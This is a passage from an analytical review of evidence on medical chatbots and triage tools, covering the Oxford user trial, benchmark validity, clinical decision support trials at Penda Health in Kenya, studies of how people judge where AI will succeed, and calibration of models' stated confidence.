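Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 95% of answers when the model worked alone, in 69% of conversations with participants, and in under 35% of final responses. The larger drop came between the conversations and the final responses, after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition.

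The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking suggestions at random. Someone without medical training has little basis for choosing between gallstones and indigestion. The scoring also explains some of the loss, because a longer list is more likely to include a correct condition.

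To see what happened earlier in the conversations, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One user with the gallstones scenario left out the location, severity and frequency of the pain. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

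The models also made mistakes. In two of the conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user added details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

In the most worrying example, two people described the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between similar messages, but only one of the users said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a relevant difference. The advice to lie down was still a mistake, because the symptoms both users reported also fit meningitis,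 which was on the doctors' list, and the model could have asked how the headache began.

The participants weren't ill, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone who has gallstones knows where it hurts and has a stronger reason to read the answer carefully than someone paid £2.25 to imagine having them. But pain and fear could also make it harder to describe symptoms. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are about two years old, and the researchers did not repeat it with newer ones. Current systems may do considerably better, because developers can train a model to ask better questions and put the most important advice first. But the trial shows that accuracy on complete cases isn't enough to establish that they do.

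### Whether other tests would have predicted the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests could have replaced the participants. They selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as their scenarios and compared each model's score with how well people did when using it. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while its users were right less than 20% of the time on the matching scenario.

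They also replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They did better than people and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing a level of care, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming a condition. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios, but they give little reason to accept simulated patients as a substitute for real ones.

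These comparisons check construct validity. MedQA may be a valid test of whether a model can answer questions about medicine, but it isn't a valid test of how well the model will help a patient, because it leaves out the steps where Bean and colleagues found the largest losses. The comparisons cover ten scenarios but only three models, so they can't show whether models with higher exam scores tend to be more helpful.

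The same weakness is common outside medicine. Sivanathan and colleagues cite *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and others, which found that researchers routinely measure an ability with tasks that do not represent it. They also cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, published up to early 2024, which found that only 5% used data from real patient care. Another review found 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data among 4,609 clinical studies up to late 2025.

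### Early and late in a diagnosis

A test can come closer to practice by presenting a case in stages. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (April 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues reported results for 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. For each case, they asked about the *differential diagnosis* (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms), then about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. They ran every case three times and collected 16,254 responses. Failure rates often exceeded 80% for the differential diagnosis and were lowest for the final diagnosis.

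The questions asked for every option that applied, and any answer that was not completely correct counted as a failure. A model that chose five of six correct diagnoses failed just like a model that chose none, so the failure rate does not mean that the models missed the patient's disease four times out of five. On the paper's more lenient accuracy measure, overall scores were between 81% and 90%, and scores on differential-diagnosis questions were only about 21 percentage points below those on final-diagnosis questions.

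All-or-nothing scoring penalizes long lists more than short ones. Suppose a model judges each option correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get a three-option list entirely right 61% of the time (0.85³), but a ten-option list only 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). These list lengths are invented, but a list of possible diagnoses is usually longer than a final answer, so the scoring probably explains some of the difference between the early and late stages. The 21-point gap suggests that some of the difference also reflects a real difference in performance.

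The hospital group Mass General Brigham said in its press release that all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. It is unclear how that figure was scored, so it may not be comparable with the 80% failure rate.

Rao and colleagues also propose a score that is meant to reward balanced ability. They plot a model's accuracy in five areas on a five-pointed chart and calculate what share of the full chart the resulting shape covers. If the accuracies are r₁ to r₅, this works out as

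(r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + r₃r₄ + r₄r₅ + r₅r₁) / 5.

A model with the same accuracy r in every area gets a score of r². On that assumption, Grok 4's score of 0.78 corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's 0.64 to about 80%. Squaring alone would widen the gap between them from about 8 points to 14, although the paper says the new score reveals differences that ordinary accuracy hides. The two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

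The newest models in the study, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, date from 2025. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the results may understate what those models could do. Newer releases generally did better than older ones from the same developer, but the weakness in differential diagnosis persisted. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow* found the same pattern in 2023, when ChatGPT was right on 76.9% of final-diagnosis questions and did worst on the initial differential.

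Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. They may be right, but no doctors took the test. Doctors might also fail many of the early questions if they had to select exactly the options in the MSD Manual's key.

### Missed emergencies and needless alarms

Two triage tools with the same overall accuracy can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who consult a tool have an emergency, and two tools each send 950 of the 1,000 to the right level of care. The first tool misses 15 emergencies and raises 35 needless alarms, while the second misses one and raises 49. If a missed emergency is as bad as 100 needless alarms, the first tool's errors do as much harm as 1,535 needless alarms, and the second's do as much as 149.

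Sending all 1,000 people to hospital would cost 980 units, less than using the first tool. But it would be poor triage. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that it would crowd emergency departments and lead to unnecessary tests. A triage test therefore has to count false alarms as well as missed emergencies.

In the Oxford trial, participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was. GPT-4o users rated urgency slightly higher than the control group did, but Bean and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. A randomly chosen GPT-4o user's response had a 53.6% chance of being more urgent than a randomly chosen control participant's (counting ties as half). The trial therefore offers no good evidence that chatbots cause many needless visits or that they help people recognise emergencies.

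Most of a model's serious errors may be failures to recommend something. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint by Wu and others on 4,249 real management decisions, in which up to 22.2% of cases had the potential for severe harm. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of the errors, so a tester who looks only for dangerous recommendations would miss most of them.

### Models compared with doctors

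Some of the strongest evidence for the models comes from direct comparisons with doctors. Sivanathan and colleagues, who oppose unsupervised triage, report that Brodeur and others found an OpenAI model better than attending physicians at every stage of diagnosis they measured. The comparison was blinded and used real emergency-department cases. *Science* published the work in 2026, but Bean and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint that appears to be an earlier version, so the model is probably about two years old.

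Sivanathan and colleagues raise two objections to using this result to support triage without a doctor. The model was not significantly better than the physicians at including the diagnoses most dangerous to miss, and its information came from notes that clinicians had written. The second objection is much weaker for a tool that advises doctors, because such a tool would normally have those notes.

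Google's AMIE is built to interview patients and take the history itself. In text consultations with actors playing patients, it matched or exceeded primary-care doctors on most measures. A later study tested it with 100 urgent-care patients, but clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, each patient had a single main complaint, and a physician supervised every conversation and could stop it. These precautions were sensible for a first study with real patients, but they mean the study can't show how the system handles an emergency that nobody has noticed.

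Another system, for online primary care, gave the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations. This figure includes only cases where the system's confidence was above a set threshold; below it, agreement was 87.0%. Sivanathan and colleagues treat this filter as a flaw in the evidence, and it does make the headline figure higher than the figure for all patients would be. But the filter also removed 82.1% of the diagnoses that reviewers later judged unrelated to the right one. A clinic could use such a system for cases above the threshold and have a clinician see the rest, as long as dangerous cases rarely pass the filter.

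The Oxford result might also have been different if the models had led the conversation. In a randomised study of 13,917 people (Breda and others, preprint, May 2026), a model that systematically interviewed users about their symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis did better than one that let users direct the conversation. Its lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. Just telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. In a 2024 study, that instruction lowered accuracy by up to 11.3%.

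As Sivanathan and colleagues describe it, this result concerns the model's conclusions. In the Oxford trial, many people received a correct suggestion but did not adopt it, and a better interview would not necessarily fix that.

### Live use in Kenya

Some of the best evidence on live use comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of its patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads their notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice. This avoids several of the steps that went wrong in Oxford, because a trained person examines the patient, writes the history and decides what to do with the tool's advice.

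Michigan Public (2026) reports that one of these officers, Njeri, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a first study of the tool, which Penda and OpenAI ran from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians at 15 clinics access to the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without.

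Korom and colleagues also report one diagnostic error avoided for about every 18 visits, a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. Together with the 16% relative reduction, this implies that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%. The same calculation for treatment errors gives a fall from about 55% to 48%. The tool seems to have helped, but many visits still had errors.

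The benefit also depended on how Penda introduced the tool. An early version gave its advice when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. In the first month of the study, visits ended with an unresolved red alert only slightly less often when the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and they acted on the alerts more often.

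The ratings call for some caution because the doctors judged written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve their ratings more than their care. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026) reports a similar concern from Rwanda, where evaluators appeared to favour the models' structured and comprehensive answers. OpenAI also funded the Penda study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

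*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second trial, whose main outcome was whether patients did better. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which again used GPT-4o. A panel of experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

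Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. In absolute terms, the likely range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

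Expert reviewers did rate the care more highly. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The main outcome may have changed little despite better decisions because treatment rarely fails within 14 days in any case. Agweyu and colleagues add that Penda's standards were already fairly high, and that clinics with less support might benefit more.

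The tool appeared safe, though it sometimes gave bad advice. The experts judged 91.8% of 1,000 red-alert responses to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An earlier safety study at the Penda clinics, which Sivanathan and colleagues cite, found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits but found no patients harmed as a result. In the randomised trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the control group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool.

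Neither Penda study tested a newer model. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice that arrives after the decision is of little use. A slower reasoning model with better exam scores would therefore not necessarily have done more good, though a newer model that is both faster and more accurate might. Testing whether it reduces deaths and hospital admissions would require a much bigger trial, because these events are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that detecting a modest difference could require more than 100,000 patients.

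## How people guess where a model will succeed

Most people who use a language model have to decide which tasks it can handle, and they often judge from a few answers they have seen. Clinicians at the Penda clinics didn't have to make that decision, because AI Consult commented on whatever notes they wrote.

### Who chooses the questions

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed mix of questions. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x) be that question's share of the mix. The model's performance is the sum over all questions of

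p(x) × t(x).

When users choose the questions, the mix depends on the model, because people choose after seeing some of what it can do. Vafa and colleagues write h(x | f) for the mix that people give to a model f. Its performance in use is the sum of

h(x | f) × t(x).

A model that gets right everything another model does, and more, can still score lower when users choose the questions, as the model that couldn't do single-variable calculus did. This can never happen when both models face the same fixed mix of questions.

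Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any such pair of models, provided the better one makes at least one mistake and the worse one gets at least one question right. The proof uses hypothetical users who give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the worse model only a question it gets right. Nobody behaves like that, so the proof doesn't show how common reversals are, which depends on how people form their expectations.

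### What people infer from one answer

The *human generalization function* is the rule by which people change their belief about a model's answer to one question after seeing its answer to another. To measure it, Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey that didn't name a particular model. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate or kept it. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles.

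For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This is reasonable, since a model's answer to a question about a television sitcom is little evidence about its arithmetic. Because random pairs were an inefficient way to collect data, the researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to select most of the later pairs. As a result, the data contain more pairs that people see as related than a random sample would.

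The changes in people's beliefs were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT could tell which was which 81% of the time. Guessing based only on whether the model's first answer was correct would be right 60% of the time. GPT-4 reached 64% after seeing ten examples, although the researchers note that different prompts might have improved this.

Wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones. For random pairs, BERT predicted an average probability of 0.46 that a person would revise their estimate after a wrong answer, compared with 0.32 after a right one. This may be reasonable, since someone who expects a model to be right 80% of the time learns more from a wrong answer than from another right one.

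Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test of whether people judge other people better than they judge models. They used questions on high-school chemistry and logical deduction, and told participants that the answers came from humans or AI systems without saying which. Participants predicted the humans' answers better than the models'. They were also right more often about humans when they were more confident, but this relationship was less clear for models. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so these results are suggestive at best.

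### Whether better models do worse in use

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight models. For each question, let b be a person's belief that the model will answer correctly, let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let α be the cost of an error. The score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

A person gets credit for trusting the model when it is right and for doubting it when it is wrong, with justified doubt counting α times as much as justified trust. The researchers averaged this credit over 500 pairs of questions and divided by the highest average possible for that model, so perfect beliefs would score 1. The table shows the scores for beliefs about five of the models at four values of α.

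| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 is the best of the eight models when right and wrong answers count equally, but the worst at the 99% threshold, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, is best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident in them, so that people use them too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

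The evidence for this conclusion is quite weak. The reversal appears only at very strict thresholds. GPT-4 is still the best model at 90%, and on a second measure in the same paper it is still the best at 95%. The gap at 99% is only 0.013, and the researchers give no margin of error. Suppose GPT-4 got 100 of the 500 questions wrong, and beliefs about those questions had a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of its score would then be about 0.015, which is larger than the gap. (Comparing models on the same questions removes some of this noise.)

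The score also doesn't reflect how often a model is wrong. At the 99% threshold α is 99, so for a model that is right 80% of the time, wrong answers account for 19.8 of the 20.6 points available, or 96%. GPT-4's score of 0.379 therefore means that people would give it roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it gets wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. But GPT-4 gets far fewer questions wrong. If, hypothetically, GPT-4 failed 20 questions in 100 and Alpaca failed 60, and users handed over each question with a probability equal to their belief that the model would answer it correctly, they would get about 12 wrong answers from GPT-4 and 37 from Alpaca.

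The researchers simulated people's beliefs about these eight models with BERT, trained on the survey, instead of asking people directly. The simulated person sees a model answer one random question, then becomes more or less confident about its answer to another. GPT-4 gets the first question right more often than Alpaca, so it raises confidence more often, including confidence in wrong answers. This alone could lower GPT-4's score at strict thresholds, even if its mistakes were unsurprising.

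All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with models from 2025 or 2026. Vafa and colleagues' general argument doesn't depend on the particular models, but the test results are not good evidence that today's best models are worse than weaker ones in high-stakes use.

### Judging a model like a student

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI system as they would judge a student, by assuming that it has a general level of ability and that tasks hard for people are also hard for it.

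This works well for students. Suppose, as an invented example, that a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A weak student solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. A strong student solves the easy one 98.8% of the time and the hard one 50% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the student is strong, given a single result.

| Result | Chance that the student is strong |
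|---|---|
| Fails the easy problem | 11% |
| Fails the hard problem | 36% |
| Solves the easy problem | 52% |
| Solves the hard problem | 83% |

Failing an easy problem and solving a hard one are by far the most informative results. But if a system's chance of success has nothing to do with how hard people find a problem, then failing an easy problem is no worse a sign than failing a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux use the term *human projection* for applying the student's rule to an AI system. They represent the difficulty that a person believes a task has for the system as

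λ × (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (difficulty for the system),

where λ runs from 0, for no projection, to 1, for full projection.

Because the car wash answer is a failure on an easy task and passing a licensing exam is a success on a hard one, projection would lead people to infer too much from both.

### Predicting ChatGPT's answers to maths problems

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans doesn't predict the system's performance. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test to online participants and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the average participant 67%. ChatGPT's failure rate was about a fifth whether people found the problems easy or hard.

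In a further experiment from December 2023, 222 people predicted another person's answers and 911 predicted ChatGPT's, with small payments for accurate predictions. Participants solved each problem themselves before predicting. On average, those predicting ChatGPT's answers expected it to be right about 90% of the time on the easiest problems and about 65% on the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easy problems and too pessimistic for the hard ones. Those predicting another person's answers expected about 85% and 30%. Difficulty affected predictions about half as much for ChatGPT as for people, partly because participants seem to think that machines are better at maths in general.

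The researchers then showed each participant one of ChatGPT's answers to a different problem and asked for a new prediction. As expected, successes on hard problems raised predictions more than successes on easy ones, and failures on easy problems lowered them more than failures on hard ones. According to the paper's estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised predictions by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference between easy and hard problems was only about 5 points.

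These results are good evidence that people project human difficulty onto AI, at least when they see a single answer. How much this misleads them depends on the system and the task. On the Polish medical exams, human difficulty also predicted older models' performance very poorly, but it may be a better guide elsewhere. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that projection is irrational. A typical user knows very little about how a system works or what its developers trained it on, so a comparison with people is a natural starting point. Someone who ignored this comparison and learned about each kind of task separately would avoid the error, but might take much longer to learn anything useful.

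### All or nothing

More experience doesn't necessarily correct the error. Dreyfuss and Raux model a firm that can assign human-easy and human-hard tasks to either people or an AI system. If the firm fully projects human difficulty onto the system, it ends up using the system for both kinds of task or neither, even when using it for only one would be best. Once the firm sees that the system beats people at one kind, it concludes that the system has more ability and so must beat them at the other kind too.

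The researchers tested this with problems in two colours, blue for those that were easy for people and green for those that were hard. Humans got 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI system got 66% of each right. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the system, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten problems of each colour.

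The best plan is to give the blue problems to people and the green ones to the system, for an average of 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers. Giving everything to the system yields 13.2, and giving everything to people yields 10.1. So in this experiment, using the system for everything lost only 1.2 correct answers compared with the best plan, while not using it at all lost 4.3.

The researchers also varied how human the system seemed. One group saw "Morgan", which had a name and a human-like logo and displayed its answers as if it were typing. The other group saw a "black box" that the researchers described without reference to a person. With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the system everything, compared with 15% for the black box. Fewer participants chose the best plan with Morgan (55%) than with the black box (73%).

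The two groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier, larger sample, with about 150 people in each group, also showed less over-use with the black box, but no increase in the share choosing the best plan. The researchers suspected that participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they repeated the experiment with the problems labelled as grade-school or high-school level. That explanation is plausible, but the increase in people choosing the best plan is less certain than the fall in over-use, because the larger sample didn't show it.

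The black box also lowered people's general expectations of the system, which could by itself reduce over-use, without any change in projection. But the effect on over-use remained when the researchers controlled for participants' initial expectations. By the end of the practice rounds, people who had used the black box no longer assumed that good performance on one colour meant good performance on the other. A less human presentation seems to help people notice uneven ability, although many noticed it with Morgan too.

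### Wrong answers that no person would give

In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux studied a kind of projection unrelated to difficulty. They used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches the user's question to a stock of prepared questions and returns an answer that the site's staff have checked, instead of writing its own advice. Most of its answers are very useful, but sometimes it matches the question to the wrong one and returns good advice about something else.

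Some of these misunderstandings look more human than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person might conceivably make the first mistake. The researchers found pairs of real failures that parents had rated equally useless, even though they thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to make one than the other.

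They then showed 905 parents and expecting parents five real conversations, three helpful and two in which the chatbot failed. About half saw failures that a person might make, and the rest saw the stranger ones. The strange failures reduced estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the human-looking ones did, and trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. After human-looking failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after strange ones.

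The researchers also checked who used the chatbot over the next three weeks. The shares were 3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 and 6 people. The difference is barely significant and rests on very few users, so the choice of link is better evidence.

Dreyfuss and Raux treat the strange failures as no more informative than the others, because Dewey's measure of similarity between texts differs from a person's. This seems right for judging how often Dewey gives useful answers. People who left because of a bizarre answer gave up a tool that mostly works. For medical use, strange failures are harder to compare with other failures, since an answer about baby food is at least easy to recognise as a mistake.

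### An experiment where easy errors didn't matter

If people assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI, they should be less willing to use a system that fails easy tasks than one that fails hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 US adults and an AI tool that turned written instructions into diagrams.

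Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the easiest diagrams or on the hardest. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. For each task the researchers drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

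More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But bids differed little between people who had seen errors on easy diagrams ($0.23 on average) and those who had seen errors on hard ones ($0.25). The difference was in the direction that projection predicts but wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16).

Two other results suggest that easy errors had some effect. Easy errors lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them slightly more than hard errors did (p = 0.036, or about 0.07 if the test allows for a difference in either direction). And among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. This second result comes from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons. Anthis and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons,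 but the result still needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Reconciling the findings

The two sets of results may not conflict. In Dreyfuss and Raux's maths experiment, each participant saw one answer before revising a prediction. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw the same ten tasks, so people who saw the tool fail easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. Projection makes easy failures count more against the tool and hard successes count more in its favour, and these effects can cancel out.

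In the invented example of the student, failing the easy problem and solving the hard one gives the same evidence about ability as the reverse. Failing the easy problem multiplies the odds that the student is strong by 0.122, and solving the hard one multiplies them by 5, for a combined factor of 0.61. Failing the hard problem multiplies the odds by 0.556, and solving the easy one by 1.098, which also gives 0.61. Either way, the chance that the student is strong falls from 50% to 38%. The results match because, when success follows the formula from item response theory and every question has the same discrimination, only the number of correct answers is evidence of ability, not which answers they were.

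So a person could project human difficulty fully onto the diagram tool and still bid the same in both groups. Other formulas that fit Dreyfuss and Raux's assumptions would leave some difference between the bids, but probably a smaller one than a single answer would produce. The same reasoning suggests that people's opinions of a model will depend heavily on which stories they hear. With the numbers in the example, someone who hears only about a success on a hard task would put the chance that the model is strong at 83%, someone who hears only about a failure on an easy task at 11%, and someone who hears about both at 38%.

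The diagram experiment could also have missed a small effect. In the maths experiment, failing an easy problem lowered predictions by about 5 points more than failing a hard one. With a reward of $0.50, a 5-point difference is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues planned their sample to detect differences of about 5 cents. Their result is compatible with an effect anywhere from about 3 cents in the predicted direction to about 1 cent in the opposite direction.

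Bids seem to be an imprecise measure of what participants believed. If participants had expected the success rates they had just seen and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents. Their actual bids dropped by 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, so some may have doubted their own skill more than the tool's, and others may have disliked gambling.

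The tasks differed as well. The maths failures that participants saw were on easy problems, which about 9% of people got wrong, or hard ones, which about 77% got wrong. A seven-box diagram is more work than a three-box one, but most people could draw either. Projection has less effect when the gap in difficulty is smaller. People's expectations may also have changed since 2023, as more people have heard that AI systems can fail at simple things. The stronger reaction among people who rarely follow AI fits this explanation, though only loosely.

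Anthis and colleagues distinguish *alignment*, which is how well a tool's pattern of successes and failures matches what the user expected, from *clarity*, which is how sure the user is about where the tool will succeed. People can rely on a tool that doesn't resemble them. A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can and can't do. Alignment helps users reach clarity from fewer examples, but experience or an obvious pattern can also give them clarity.

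In the diagram experiment, the pattern was obvious in both groups because the tasks came roughly in order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the results before bidding. Anthis and colleagues expect that errors with no visible pattern would reduce people's reliance more than errors in unexpected places, but this is untested. They propose an experiment that varies the two separately.

Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with coloured problems offers some evidence that people can manage a system's uneven ability when a label shows where it is weak. The system did worse than people on problems that people find easy, a pattern people misjudge when they assume that a system finds the same problems hard as they do. But each problem had a coloured border, and after 30 examples of each colour, most people in both groups chose the best plan.

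Medical questions have no coloured border to show when a model is likely to be wrong, and the user may also easily overlook the detail in a patient's case that misleads the model.

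## Why wrong answers are accepted

Users who don't know a subject well enough to check a model's answer have to judge it by indirect signs, such as how sure the model sounds and how good its explanation seems. These signs are somewhat informative, but less than people tend to assume.

### Measuring a model's confidence

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in two main ways. They can read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, such as A, B, C and D, or ask it to state a percentage. The stated percentage is generated text like any other, and it may not match the probabilities. Most users see neither, so they can judge the model's confidence only from the wording of its answer.

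The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers group a model's answers by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
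| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The calibration error is

0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.095,

so the model's confidence is off by 9.5 percentage points on average. Comparing its average confidence (83.5%) with its overall accuracy (78%) would suggest a gap of only 5.5 points, because the model is too cautious at 60% and this partly offsets its overconfidence at 95%.

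A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help users find wrong answers. If this model had given every answer 78% confidence, its calibration error would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which 22 answers were wrong. Researchers also measure *discrimination*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's actual confidence in the example gives 0.55 (counting ties as half), so it would hardly help users find the errors.

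A model's internal probabilities tend to be well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains that if a model systematically gave its likelier answers too much or too little probability, its predictions would score worse, so training tends to correct this. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model give answers that earn a reward, which doesn't necessarily preserve calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before this second stage and matched it less closely afterwards.

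### Stated confidence on medical questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
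| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The best models' calibration is off by about six points, much less than that of the open models that took the Spanish exam. But more accurate models aren't always better calibrated. Gemini 2.5 ranked second on accuracy but fifth on calibration, because it was overconfident. GPT-4o, which Penda used in both of its trials, had the worst calibration.

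Calibration also varied by specialty, so a good average doesn't guarantee good calibration in every field. Averaged over the models, the error was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were consistently overconfident. Some of this difference is probably chance, because these are the best and worst of 20 specialties, and with 100 questions, a model's accuracy in one specialty has a standard error of about three percentage points. MedMCQA also comes from Indian entrance exams, so some preventive medicine questions may depend on Indian policy, much as Korean regulations caused errors on the Korean exams.

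A model can have a calibration error of 0.10 without being confidently wrong about anything. For example, a model that gave every answer 60% confidence and was right half the time would have that error. So Boie and colleagues are wrong to say that an error of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten.

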